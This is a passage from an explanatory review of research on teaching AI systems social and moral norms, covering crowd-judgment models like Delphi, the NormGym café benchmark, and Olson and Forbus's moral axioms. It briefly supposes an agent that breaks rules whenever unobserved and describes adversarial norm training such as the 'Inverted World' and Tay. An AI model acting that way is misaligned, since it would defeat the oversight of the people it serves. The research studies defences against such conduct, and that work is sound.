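A high score on held-out examples can also come from clues in how people wrote the examples. Ben Fitzgerald tested for this in 2024, in a four-week project for BlueDot's AI alignment course. He used contrast sets, in which a tester alters a few words of an example so that the right answer changes, then checks whether the classifier's answer changes too. Classifiers trained on Moral Stories scored 99.8% before the edits and as low as 51% after edits of three to five words. When he instead added wording that hinted at one of the answers, accuracy fell to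 77%.

The meaning of the 51% score depends on how the test set was built. If every story had a new right answer, a classifier that ignored the edits would score close to zero, so 51% would mean that the tested classifier followed about half of them. If half the stories were originals, 51% would mean that it followed almost none of the edits. Either result is bad for a system that should distinguish killing a bear to save a child from killing one to please a child.

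Moral Stories may make high scores unusually easy. *Evaluating Gender Bias of LLMs in Making Morality Judgements* (2024), which used the 12,000 stories for another purpose, removed the norms and consequences because these explain why an action was moral or immoral. Fitzgerald's small student project tested classifiers trained for one dataset, so his figures do not carry over to Delphi or to current language models. But they show why a score of 92.8% on more examples of the same kind is weak evidence that a system has learned the norms behind them.

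### What language models already know

Jiang and colleagues concluded from GPT-4's lower score that AI systems need explicit moral textbooks. Newer models make this less obvious. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) had 555 Americans rate everyday behaviours in particular places, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus, from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). About 40 people rated each of the 555 combinations of 37 behaviours and 15 places. The averages had a median standard error of 0.32. This implies that individual ratings typically had a standard deviation of about two points, so averaging reduced the error roughly sixfold.

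The researchers then asked language models to estimate each average. GPT-4.5's estimates were off by 0.68 points, closer on average than any of the 555 participants came with their ratings. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each came closer than at least 96% of the participants.

The comparison favours the models, because the participants gave their own ratings while the models predicted the average. Somebody who knows that most people dislike singing on buses, but likes it herself, would count as inaccurate. Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate appropriateness are largely estimating the shared standard. They also suggest a fairer test, in which people would predict the average too.

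The models made similar errors. All four rated mumbling at the movies much less appropriate than people did (between 1.0 and 1.9, against 4.0), perhaps because "mumble" sounds negative and the models did not account for it being the polite way to talk in a cinema. Three of the four rated reading in church far too low, though people may have taken this to mean reading hymns or scripture. Across all 555 combinations, the errors of any two models correlated at between 0.29 and 0.60, so averaging several models' ratings would remove only part of the error.

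A model that accurately estimates how people rate an act may still misjudge how they would respond to it. In *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026), most proprietary models came close to human ratings of how appropriate a situation was, while open models gave exaggerated ratings. But when someone broke a norm, the models leaned towards intervening, whereas people preferred restraint. Open models also overpredicted by up to 27% how often observers would feel anger.

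Strimling and colleagues take their result as evidence that a system can learn norms from text alone. Commercial models are a poor test of this, since their developers also train them on people's ratings of answers. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) avoided this problem in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* by using four open models trained only to predict text. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, uses no human labels. It starts by randomly labelling a few statements as true or false. It then labels more statements and revises earlier labels, mostly keeping changes that make each label easier for the model to predict from all the others, and it removes contradictions.

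On 2,024 examples from the Norm Bank, every model's resulting labels matched the crowdworkers' at least 81% of the time. The smallest Llama model had done little better than chance when simply asked for labels. Models fine-tuned on their own labels did about as well as models fine-tuned on human labels. The method did worst on utilitarian comparisons of which outcome is more pleasant, where the smaller Llama model reached only 60%.

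So the models had already learned much of what the crowdworkers would say before anyone taught them to judge. But the crowdworkers' labels were still the measure of success, so agreement with them cannot show that the models avoided the crowdworkers' prejudices. On the human-rights statements, where the correct answer was that every group has every right, the method failed in 4.1% of cases, compared with about 12% when the same models were asked directly and 1.3% for Delphi. The comparison with Delphi is rough because the models and the form of the question differed, but human labels gathered partly to counter prejudice may still have been worth having.

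### From what people think to what one should do

Delphi outputs "it's wrong" with no indication of who thinks so. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, objected more to this move from reporting opinions to issuing verdicts than to any particular mistake. If the Norm Bank were a perfect sample of what Americans think, it would be a good opinion survey. But Delphi judges new cases, and "it's wrong" is guidance on how to act. Its verdicts therefore present the average opinion as correct, although nobody has argued that it is.

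Supporters of this view compare it to a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average came out very close. Moral judgments can't be checked against a measurement as those guesses could, and the majority may be wrong. In parts of Europe most people hold anti-Roma views, and a model trained on their judgments could learn those views as morality.

Jiang and colleagues had presented the diversity of the judgments in the Norm Bank as a strength. Talat and colleagues think it helps a survey and harms a source of verdicts, since a survey can report that people disagree, while a system that must answer "okay" or "wrong" has to overrule somebody. The people it overrules have nobody to argue with. A crowdworker could defend her judgment or change her mind, but once a model has merged it with a million others, no one is answerable for the result. Talat and colleagues call this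 "populism without democracy". (Letting the public draft written principles would meet this complaint better, since people can dispute those.)

The objection is strongest for moral norms. The ox comparison works rather well for conventions, because what the members of a group expect of each other largely determines what the convention is. If nearly everyone in a town thinks people should queue at the bakery, then people should queue there, and a good survey would show this. But Jiang and colleagues cannot easily use this defence, because they deliberately put moral and conventional judgments into one collection, citing psychologists who doubt that the distinction holds up. Talat and colleagues also found matters of health and religion in the collection, such as whether to drink soy milk with a soy allergy or coffee as a Mormon.

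In the 2025 paper, Jiang and colleagues reply that releasing the Norm Bank records particular people's judgments without endorsing them, and that Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's decisions. They also accept that crowds share prejudices. Rawls himself later held that principles of justice must be able to overrule common opinion, and Jiang and colleagues favour a hybrid that combines people's judgments with such principles. Their prototype added ten general moral rules, such as "do not kill", to Delphi's predictions. This raised accuracy by 3.7 points on difficult questions from the public demonstration and lowered it by 2.0 points on the Norm Bank.

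This concedes much of the objection. The remaining defence is that Delphi only predicts, which is true only while people use it for predicting. In some uses, its predictions of crowdworkers' opinions have determined what a machine does. Jiang and colleagues list among its benefits that others have used it to steer agents in a text-based game away from harmful acts, and they used it themselves to choose the more moral sentences for stories.

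### What is left for one teacher

The care-home resident can leave out most instructions if the model already knows what most people in her country expect. She doesn't need to tell the robot not to shout at visitors, for example. She does need to tell it how her care home differs, but she can't see which defaults it has. On film night, a robot using the estimates that Strimling and colleagues collected might hush residents for mumbling, and she wouldn't learn of the error until then.

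Learning from many people's judgments helps least with local norms. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, compared four models' estimates with ratings from more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. The estimates varied between societies less than half as much as the ratings did. The models were also poor at telling which societies were stricter about a given behaviour; for the average scenario, the correlation between estimates and ratings across societies was only between 0.23 and 0.33. They did better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper. Prompts in the local language helped a little. However, people in Algeria and Saudi Arabia had taken the same survey in Arabic, and no model reproduced the difference between their ratings when prompted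 in either English or Arabic.

It is unclear whether the models lack this knowledge or the prompts failed to elicit it. When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave estimates closest to those they gave for the United States. Far less has been written about a single common room than about Algeria, so a model presumably has to infer the room's norms from those of some larger group, unless a resident describes them.

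New norms pose a similar problem, because a collection of judgments can only reflect the time when people gave them. For example, people are now forming expectations about what AI systems may do for them. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?* (2026), participants judged how one player should divide a sum of money with another. They rated the same divisions, especially the stingier ones, as less appropriate when a language model made them on somebody's behalf than when a person did. A model that had learned only from judgments about people would not learn this difference.

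A teacher whose norm contradicts the majority's has the hardest task. In training like Delphi's, her sentence would be one among 1.7 million. Alizadeh and colleagues' method might reverse her judgment, since it looks for labels that fit with all the others. She could still state her norm in the prompt, but it would have to override what the model learned from the crowd. But when Fitzgerald attached a misleading norm to the stories, accuracy fell only from 99.8% to 98.8%, which suggests that the classifiers hardly used the stated norm. A developer might welcome that stability, but it would also make a robot ignore a house rule that a resident had just given it.

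## The view that norms must be learned from how people behave and react

The care-home resident can state a house rule only if it occurs to her that the robot doesn't know it. Everybody in the common room may treat the chair by the window as Frank's although nobody has said so, and that expectation may be gone a week after he moves out. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who co-authored *NormGym* and *Reading the Room*, argued in *Alignment is social* (2025) that static documents such as constitutions are not enough to align an AI system with a society, because the society's norms change and the system has to adapt.

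### Why instructions run out

In *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell divide normative competence into three abilities: detecting social sanctions, working out which behaviours prompted them and adjusting later actions accordingly. They borrow an example from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, who proposed testing an AI agent by giving it $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on a retail website. The agent would have to choose suppliers, write advertisements, hire people and set prices during shortages, and nobody writing the instruction could foresee all of these choices.

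Employers have the same problem with contracts, which never cover everything. People fill the gaps by appealing to the norms and laws around them, but those have gaps too. Hadfield and colleagues imagine a retailer with a supplier whose salesperson sends emails with negative remarks about a political party. One community might expect the retailer to drop the supplier, while another might think the salesperson's opinions are irrelevant to business. An agent that knows the norms "be civil" and "respect free speech" still has to work out which one its community would apply.

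They look to people's reactions for the answer because, like Li and colleagues, they explain norms by the sanctions behind them. They add that members of the group must be willing to punish a violation even when they are not the victims, if only by mocking the offender or refusing to do business with him. By this standard, a newcomer learns little from a sign that forbids food in the common room if residents eat there every day and nobody minds.

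Hadfield and colleagues object to giving an AI a finished list of norms in advance, but they still see a role for telling. They accept that where a group has no formal authority, one can learn its norms by asking members as well as by watching them, since people may share beliefs that their behaviour doesn't show. They also want new public institutions that AI agents could consult about what a community accepts, because there are many cases that even a competent agent could not settle alone.

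They also give competence a numerical definition, which one can write roughly as follows. Let $\theta$ stand for a community's norms and sanctions, and let $\mu$ describe how likely the agent is to meet each kind of community. An agent with policy $\pi$, meaning its way of choosing actions, is competent to within $\epsilon$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}\big[V_\theta(\pi^*_\theta) - V_\theta(\pi)\big] \le \epsilon$$

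Here $V_\theta$ is how well an agent does in the community after subtracting its losses from sanctions, and $\pi^*_\theta$ is the policy of an agent that knew the norms from the start. If an agent can discover a rule only by breaking it, $\epsilon$ cannot be zero, because every newcomer is sanctioned for at least one mistake. Telling the newcomer the rule avoids that sanction.

A competent agent may not be trustworthy, since one that predicted sanctions perfectly could break rules whenever nobody was looking. Hadfield and colleagues therefore also want agents to have normative compliance. They measure it by how many more punishable acts, including those that go unpunished, an agent commits than it would if it followed the community's established pattern.

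### Why the tests use silly rules

Both groups test models on invented norms that the researchers call "silly rules", arbitrary norms that a group nevertheless enforces. A model that keeps its voice down in a library may have learned to do so from text rather than from the people there. But no text explains that customers in a certain café queue in a zigzag, so a model that queues correctly must have learned to do so in the café.

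Real groups also enforce such rules, such as dress codes, and may even benefit from them. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) makes that claim for artificial agents, and Wynn and colleagues call silly rules essential to the stability of a normative system. One plausible reason is that serious offences are rare, so a newcomer seldom sees whether people would act against them. A dress code lets people show every day that they enforce their rules.

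Silly rules make the test clean, but they remove a clue that newcomers normally have, which is the rule's purpose. A new carer who sees staff move a chair out of the corridor can guess that it was in the way of residents with walking frames, and can then apply the rule to a laundry trolley. A zigzag queue has no purpose to guess. Scores on silly rules may therefore underestimate how well a model would learn sensible ones.

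### How NormGym works

The learning part of NormGym takes place in a simulated café on a small grid. Six to ten agents move around it, and only one of them, the newcomer, runs on the model under test. The others follow a route-planning program that obeys a hidden norm, except for one that ignores the norm so that the newcomer can observe violations. The simulation lets agents break the norm, but an agent that does so is marked with a red X for one step and loses 20 points, twice what it earns for reaching a goal.

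Li and colleagues wrote 50 norms in four families. Access norms restrict where agents may go; for example, everyone must leave by the left door. Procedure norms restrict how or when agents move, such as by allowing moves only on even-numbered turns. Coordination norms set the shape of the queue at the counter. Allocation norms determine who gets a shared resource, such as by assigning each door to agents with a certain shirt colour.

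The newcomer spends 200 steps in the café. At each step the model chooses a move and may revise a written hypothesis about the norm. Li and colleagues then freeze the hypothesis and start new episodes, three in the café and three in an unfamiliar place such as a library or a bank. Joint success means completing the whole task, such as reaching the counter and then leaving, without ever breaking the norm. In every test the shortest route breaks the norm, so an agent cannot comply by luck.

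The table gives joint success in the café, in percent. The fourth column of figures comes from a separate condition in which Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the true norm.

| Norm family | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access (12 norms) | 69.4 | 69.4 | 36.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Procedure (11) | 48.5 | 45.5 | 0 | 84.8 | 100 |
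| Coordination (16) | 66.7 | 20.8 | 37.5 | 91.7 | 88 |
| Allocation (11) | 30.3 | 48.5 | 15.2 | 84.8 | 67 |
| All | 55.3 | 44.0 | 24.0 | 90.7 | 88 |

The four smaller open models that Li and colleagues tested scored between 0 and 3.3%. What the better models learned mostly carried over to unfamiliar places. Opus 5 scored 51.3% there and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 40.7%, though Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to 16.7%.

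The human figure of 88% counts only the best attempt at each norm. Fifty people each tried two of 25 randomly chosen norms, so each norm had about four attempts. If each person had only an even chance of solving a norm, at least one of four people would still solve it 94% of the time. The 88% therefore shows that people can solve most of these norms, which is what Li and colleagues wanted to check, but it doesn't show that a typical person does better than Opus 5.

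### What happened when the model was told the norm

The most important comparison for lay teaching is between GPT-5.6 Sol's two columns. Its joint success rose from 44.0% (66 of 150 episodes) to 90.7% (136 of 150) once it had the norm. The café, tasks and model were the same, so most of its failures happened because it hadn't learned the norm rather than because it couldn't follow it.

The gain was largest for queues, from 20.8% to 91.7%. A queue norm specifies a whole path across the grid, and at any moment an observer sees only the part where agents are standing. Door norms were easier to discover and gained less. Even when given the norm, the model failed in about 15% of the procedure and allocation episodes, where it had to count turns or track who was sitting where.

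The researchers, rather than a lay teacher, supplied the norm. They described one queue as "Two staircase steps to the right, then straight away from the counter." A customer would more likely say "we sort of line up diagonally here" and point. So the family that gained most from being told the norm is also one where an ordinary person might struggle to state it accurately. The 90.7% shows only how much an accurate statement helped one model, since Li and colleagues did not repeat the test with the others. A vaguer statement would presumably help less.

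### Why the models learned so little from watching

Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol rate how closely each model's written hypothesis, including its own, matched the true norm at each step. The stronger models' hypotheses improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then stopped improving, although the models kept breaking norms and incurring penalties. The hypotheses improved most after the newcomer's own violations, less after it saw another agent penalised, and hardly at all after it saw others comply. Human participants, by contrast, reported relying mainly on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own violations.

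In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol hypothesised that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another group. Between steps 40 and 96, other agents made 173 such moves in plain view without penalty. The model did not change its hypothesis until the newcomer itself was penalised at step 96.

NormGym penalises every violation, so a single unpenalised move should have refuted the hypothesis. Even an observer who thought that half of all violations went unpenalised should have abandoned it quickly. If the rule existed, ten unpenalised moves in a row would have a probability of $(1/2)^{10}$, or about one in a thousand. Forgetting doesn't explain the failure, because the model's memory covered the last ten steps, which would have included about thirty such moves at an average of three per step.

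Part of the difference may come from how the evidence reached the models. The prompt mentioned in words when the newcomer had received a penalty, while the penalties of others appeared as marks in the picture. (Elsewhere, Li and colleagues list everyone's penalties in the written description of the scene as well, so it is unclear how much this mattered.)

Of the separate rules in Opus 5's final hypotheses, 43% had no basis in the true norm. In one case, the model correctly described a queue that bends to the left but added an exit route and several areas to keep out of. A care robot that learned this way might follow the residents' actual norm but needlessly avoid half of the room.

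Other kinds of learner do extract norms from compliant behaviour. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) describes agents that quickly learn norms by observing experienced agents. A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to each candidate rule and lowers it whenever somebody does what the rule would forbid. Unlike a language model, it must start with a set of candidate rules, but the result suggests that the weakness lies in how current language models use observations rather than in observation itself.

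Penalties alone did not teach the norms either. Li and colleagues trained a conventional reinforcement learning agent from scratch for a million steps on each norm. Without penalties for violations or collisions, the agent completed every task in the café. With them, it mostly learned that moving was risky, so it stood still for more than half of its steps and completed only 10.7% of the tasks.

### Trying to train the skill

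Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. They compared four kinds of exercise: picking the true norm from a list, choosing a permissible move, judging whether another agent's move broke the norm, and a mixture of the last two.

The model became much better at the exercises. Its accuracy at judging other agents' moves, for example, rose from 53.4% to 79.9%. But that training left its joint success at zero when it entered the café as a newcomer. The mixture worked best, raising joint success from 0 to 13.7% (7 of 51 episodes). Even then, the model's hypotheses barely changed in response to what others did. Larger models might benefit more from such training, since this one completed less than a quarter of its tasks to begin with.

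### Copying habits along with norms

Someone who learns norms by watching a group has to separate what it requires from what its members happen to do. Wynn and colleagues tested this with an AI agent that joins two others in answering difficult exam questions. The other two share their reasoning with the newcomer only if its messages follow a hidden norm, such as writing "brimble" in place of "because". Otherwise they reply "No response," which is the only penalty. The experiment includes 48 such norms.

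A record of earlier discussions was not enough for the newcomer to learn the norms, even when it ran on a Claude Sonnet model. Wynn and colleagues therefore added a "normative module" that analyzes the other agents' messages and edits the newcomer's drafts to fit. The module helped a good deal, though how much depended on the norm and the model.

They then gave the other agents personal habits that nobody enforced. In one community, the norm was to include a certain symbol, while a triangle sign and the words "side" and "velmish" were only habits. The rule the module wrote required all four. Models that more often followed the true norm also copied more of the habits. Modules that compared accepted messages with rejected ones copied somewhat less, but still copied some habits.

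Children also copy pointless actions, often because they take them to be norms, but they do so less when copying has a cost. Wynn and colleagues tried the same with the models by limiting messages to 200 words and giving the other agents long-winded habits, such as writing a sonnet before answering. The newcomer did not drop the habits. With the strongest module, both its accuracy and its norm-following fell by more than half. (The limit may also have made some norms impossible to follow, if the experiment kept length rules such as writing more than 400 words.)

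Li and colleagues got a milder result. They took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved perfectly and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model kept its perfect score on six of the norms and never mistook the habit for the norm. But it had already shown it could learn these norms, and a red X appears immediately on the agent that broke the rule. Silence doesn't show what was wrong with a message, and disapproval in a care home is probably closer to silence than to a red X.

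### Systems that learn from reactions

Some researchers have built or proposed systems that learn from people's reactions without expecting anyone to explain the rules. The largest trial was on Instagram. Krishna, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Socially situated artificial intelligence enables learning from human interaction*, deployed an agent that posted questions under people's photographs, such as what kind of flowers were in a vase, to improve its ability to recognise things. It was rewarded in training for two things at once:

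$$R = \alpha R_{\text{interaction}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{knowledge}}$$

The knowledge reward favoured questions about whatever the agent recognised poorly, while the interaction reward favoured questions like those people had answered before. Over eight months and 236,000 interactions, the share of questions that received an informative answer rose from 22% to 33%. A version with only the knowledge reward asked longer and harder questions, and people increasingly ignored it. A version with only the interaction reward got the most answers but narrowed its questions to a small set.

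The people who replied were ordinary users, unlike the scripted agents in NormGym, and they taught the system without meaning to. But it learned which questions people like to answer, only a small part of what a community permits. Paid workers had checked every question for offensive content before it went online, so the system never had to learn the more serious norms from people's reactions. It also learned from hundreds of thousands of strangers, while a robot in one common room will never have that many interactions to learn from, and a resident could simply tell it to keep its questions short.

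A question may go unanswered because it was rude, dull or badly timed. Alkoby, Rath and Stone, in *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork* (2019), propose to reduce this ambiguity by giving people a separate way to signal social disapproval. In their STAR framework, a person rates how effective an action is on one channel and marks socially unacceptable actions on another. The system learns to predict both signals. It then picks the action it predicts will be most effective, checks it against a social filter, and moves on to the next best action if that one fails the check.

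Suppose the robot brings tea by the shortest route, which passes between the residents and the television. With a single rating, a resident who disliked this would have to give a low score to a prompt delivery, and the robot might learn to bring tea less often. With two channels, she can approve of the delivery and object to the route without putting the norm into words. The robot still has to work out what she objected to, because her objection would look the same whether it had blocked the screen or come too close to her chair. Alkoby and colleagues describe the design in a two-page abstract and report no experiment, so it is not known how well people would use the second channel.

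Scheutz, who made the case for instruction described earlier, has also worked on learning norms from behaviour alone. In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Scheutz and Little have a learner watch agents shop in a simulated supermarket and infer norms cautiously. The learner records an action as obligatory if every agent takes it in a given situation, and records each of their actions as permitted if they differ. It treats anything it has never seen as forbidden, unless an instruction or other evidence indicates otherwise.

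This learner committed no norm violations while it practised finding the shopping baskets, and it succeeded nearly every time from the start. A conventional learner needed about 1,500 rounds of practice to do well, and a conventional learner attempting a full shopping trip could commit more than 50 violations in one early round. Scheutz and Little's method also compared two complete trips with different shopping lists and extracted general obligations to get a basket, put something in it, pay and leave.

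However, the learner cannot distinguish actions that are obligatory from those that are merely sensible. In the basket task, it recorded a single obligatory move for 278 of the 349 squares where it had a choice, mostly because the demonstrators had all taken the same efficient route. Scheutz and Little acknowledge this problem, and also that the learner would be stuck if an accident put it on a square that no demonstrator had visited. The demonstrators were software agents that the researchers had trained with penalties for breaking 12 programmed norms, such as those against shoplifting and standing too close to others. Human shoppers would vary more in their behavior, and some would shoplift.

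### Using statements and observations together

Hadfield and colleagues are right that an AI agent will need to learn norms that nobody tells it, but the evidence shows that current language models do this poorly. That is a good reason for anyone who can state a norm to do so. An accurate statement helped GPT-5.6 Sol far more than 200 steps of experience did. Wynn and colleagues kept explicit statements out of their test because these would turn it into "mere instruction-following". That makes sense in a study of inference, but in a care home instruction-following is preferable whenever somebody can state the norm, because it is easier.

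Neither benchmark covers norms that change or that people can't put into words, which are the strongest case for this view. The researchers wrote down every hidden norm beforehand, and none changes during a test. If the residents' expectations shift from month to month, or if no resident could say what they are, comparing a model that was told the norms with one that wasn't is little help in deciding what to do. Models would then have to learn by watching, even if they remained bad at it.

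In ordinary life, people's reactions often include a statement of the norm. In the simulated communities of *Normative Modules* (2024), agents sanction each other by speaking, and one criticises another for picking apples because "in this community we are supposed to harvest berries". A newcomer that hears this learns what it did wrong and what to do instead. A resident who says "not there, that's Frank's chair" tells a robot nearly as much.

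Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest a way to combine the two sources. A language model could convert a sentence about a norm into probabilities for the rules the speaker might mean, and the learner could then revise these as it watches people. When the resident says "We take turns here", the robot might think it most likely that each turn lasts an evening, but leave some probability that it lasts one programme. If somebody else picks up the remote control when the news ends and nobody objects, the second reading becomes more likely. The resident would not have to word her rule perfectly, and the robot would have far fewer possibilities to choose between than a newcomer who had been told nothing.

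## The view that lay instruction needs fixed moral principles behind it

Suppose the care-home residents fall out with Frank and, one after another, tell the robot, "You should take Frank's water away." A robot that learned norms by adding up statements would soon adopt this as a norm. Observing people's behavior wouldn't correct the mistake if the other residents all followed the new rule and frowned at anyone who didn't.

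Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, argues that every system that learns norms only from other people has this flaw, including the one he built with Forbus the year before. He cites Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that picked up abusive opinions from Twitter users within a day. He wants machines to have some moral norms that no teacher can overwrite, while still learning conventions from people.

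### The argument from luck

A robot that has learned from its teachers that hitting people is wrong has a correct belief, but it would have believed the opposite just as readily if the teachers had been joking, tired or malicious. Philosophers call this epistemic luck. In his dissertation, Olson illustrates it with the philosopher Duncan Pritchard's story of Gullible Joe, who believes whatever people tell him. Joe's friends tell him as a joke that the moon is made of cheese. If the moon did turn out to be made of cheese, a scientist who had measured it would have known, but Joe would not, because he would have believed his friends either way.

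Joe could check his belief about the moon by joining the scientists, but he could not check a norm that way. Olson argues, following David Hume, that no observation of how things are can establish how they ought to be. If someone disputes "do not hit people", the only possible answer is a more basic norm, such as "do not harm people", and the argument ends when both sides reach norms they already accept. Olson calls these norms moral axioms and thinks a machine needs some of its own.

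The argument assumes, as Olson admits, that some norms are true regardless of what anyone believes. Someone who rejects this assumption could still want the axioms on practical grounds, so that Frank's safety does not depend on who is talking to the robot.

Conventions don't have this problem. Whether one should wear a suit to a meeting depends only on what other people expect, so learning it from them is not a matter of luck. Some conventions do become moral norms. Which side of the road people drive on is arbitrary, but once everyone drives on the right, there is a moral reason to do so too.

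Olson considers whether developers could just train a model on carefully chosen moral examples before releasing it. He objects that later training could override those examples. It would be easy to put a machine through millions of bad lessons, which might take several lifetimes with a person.

### How an axiom overrides what people teach

Olson and Forbus (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, added five axioms to their earlier system, which stores norms as frames and weighs conflicting testimony. Four axioms prohibit harming an agent, acting unfairly, hindering someone's freedom, and hindering someone's access to resources. The fifth requires helping others. The axioms are unconditional, so they apply everywhere.

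None of them mentions a specific act such as hitting or stealing. The system derives verdicts on specific acts by combining the axioms with facts about the world, using a rule called inheritance. If every case of $y$ is also a case of $x$, and $x$ is forbidden, then $y$ is forbidden:

$$(y \Rightarrow x) \ \text{and}\ \mathrm{IMP}(x) \ \text{give}\ \mathrm{IMP}(y)$$

IMP stands for "impermissible". The same holds for contexts, so something that is forbidden everywhere is also forbidden in a library.

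Olson and Forbus work through the example of kicking a dog, using only the axiom against harm. The system first sets up an imaginary case in temporary memory in which somebody hurts a dog by kicking it. It then tries to prove that this is a case of somebody harming an agent. Its knowledge base includes the facts that dogs are agents and that kicking an agent is a way of harming it. The system therefore concludes that the axiom forbids kicking a dog, although nobody has told it anything about kicking dogs.

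Olson and Forbus call a verdict derived in this way "knowledge" and one based on what people have said "belief". The system adopts its knowledge about an act if it has any, and its belief otherwise. If a thousand people said that kicking dogs is good, the system would be almost certain that people think so, and it could report this if asked about their opinions. But it would still judge the act to be forbidden.

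In the 2023 version of this rule, knowledge of any verdict on an act blocks all beliefs about that act. The formula in Olson's dissertation blocks a belief only if the same verdict is known. Taken literally, it would let a system hold that kicking dogs is forbidden, because of the axiom, and also obligatory, because people said so. The program presumably did not behave this way, since both publications report the same test results.

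### The Inverted World

To test the system, Olson and Forbus borrowed the moral-conventional task, which Elliot Turiel and other psychologists used to study how children understand rules. A researcher describes somebody breaking a rule, such as a boy entering the girls' bathroom or a child hitting their brother, and asks whether it would be OK if an authority said so. In Turiel's account, permission makes it acceptable to break a convention but does not excuse a moral violation. *Representations of moral violations* gives the reasoning behind this: an unprovoked punch in the face causes harm whatever the surrounding culture thinks of it.

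Olson and Forbus took 133 descriptions of such violations from earlier studies. Removing duplicates left 109, of which 34 were moral and 75 conventional. They then reversed every verdict to create what they call the "Inverted World", where people say that one should hit others, talk back to teachers and eat with one's fingers. They taught these verdicts to two versions of the system, one with the axioms and one without, and asked both about all 109 acts.

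| | With axioms | Without axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral cases judged correctly | 28 of 34 | 0 of 34 |
| Cases that fall under a prohibition | 27 of 27 | 0 of 27 |
| Cases that fall under the duty to help | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Reversed conventions adopted | 74 of 75 | 75 of 75 |

The version without axioms was bound to score 0 out of 34, because it had learned only from the reversed lessons. The better evidence is that the axioms blocked every harmful lesson that fell under a prohibition and interfered with only one convention. That convention concerned talking back to a teacher, which the system classified as harm because of a connection in its knowledge base. The system also gave the wrong reason for two correct verdicts. In one, it classified coercing someone with a gun as wrong because of harm, while Olson and Forbus had expected it to cite the loss of freedom.

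No lay teacher took part in the test. The system received the lessons as logical records, which Olson and Forbus had produced partly by hand. Olson's 2022 plan for such a test also included false exceptions, such as "you can harm others in a coffeeshop", but the 2023 results do not cover these. Inheritance should block them, since the axiom against harm also applies in coffee shops.

### Why the duty to help protected almost nobody

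All six moral cases the system got wrong concerned the duty to help. For example, it could not reject "you should not help someone that is injured."

The reason is the rule of inheritance, which was originally stated for obligations. If $x$ is obligatory, and doing $x$ always involves doing $y$, then $y$ is obligatory too. The rule for prohibitions follows, because forbidding an act is the same as requiring people not to do it. Kicking someone always involves harming someone, so a person who harms nobody also kicks nobody. Therefore, if people are required not to harm anyone, they are also required not to kick anyone.

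The duty to help doesn't work this way. Sharing food is a way of helping, but one can help without sharing food, so an obligation to help does not imply an obligation to share. It implies only more general obligations, such as "performing a social action", whereas a prohibition extends to more specific acts. Letting obligations extend to specific acts as well would be a mistake, because everybody would then have to help in every possible way all the time.

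Olson and Forbus connect this result to Kant's distinction between perfect and imperfect duties. A perfect duty, such as not lying, specifies exactly what to do or avoid. An imperfect duty, such as helping others, leaves open when and how much to act, so someone has to judge what it requires in each case.

In the care home, this means that whether the system accepts a cruel instruction can depend on how it is worded. The system would reject "You should take Frank's water away" if it has the information that this hinders his access to something he needs. But it would accept "You should not bring Frank any water", which would also leave him thirsty. Bringing water is only one way of helping, so no axiom makes it obligatory, and the system would treat the instruction as a convention of the house.

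Olson and Forbus suggest two solutions, which they leave to future work. One is to write more specific duties. From "donate once a year", the system could infer "help once a year", and Olson later adds "help someone who is unconscious" as another possible axiom. The other is to have the system reason about what happens if nobody helps. If leaving an unconscious person in the street leads to harm, the prohibition against harm might cover it. The second solution seems more promising because it uses the part of the system that already works, but the system would have to predict the consequences of doing nothing.

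### What the system had to know beforehand

The perfect score on prohibitions depended a good deal on preparation. When earlier studies disagreed about whether a violation was moral or conventional, Olson and Forbus chose the label that fitted their axioms. When the knowledge base lacked a concept that an axiom needed, they added it by hand. Olson's dissertation reports the same results with two further axioms, against lying and breaking agreements. In it, he says he added 120 facts and 20 rules, which is a lot for a test of 109 acts. One rule, for example, classifies banishing somebody because of a disability as discriminatory.

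Once the knowledge base connects an act to an axiom, inheritance guarantees the right verdict, so the score of 27 out of 27 shows that the program works as designed. The score gives little evidence of how often the knowledge base would contain the necessary connections for acts that nobody had prepared it for.

Gaps in the system's information are dangerous because when it cannot connect an act to an axiom, it treats the act as a matter of convention and accepts what its teachers say. A robot that had no record of Frank's diabetes would accept "You should give Frank a second dessert". The learner that Scheutz and Little built for their simulated supermarket does the opposite and treats anything unfamiliar as forbidden. That default would be safer here, but it would make the robot harder to teach.

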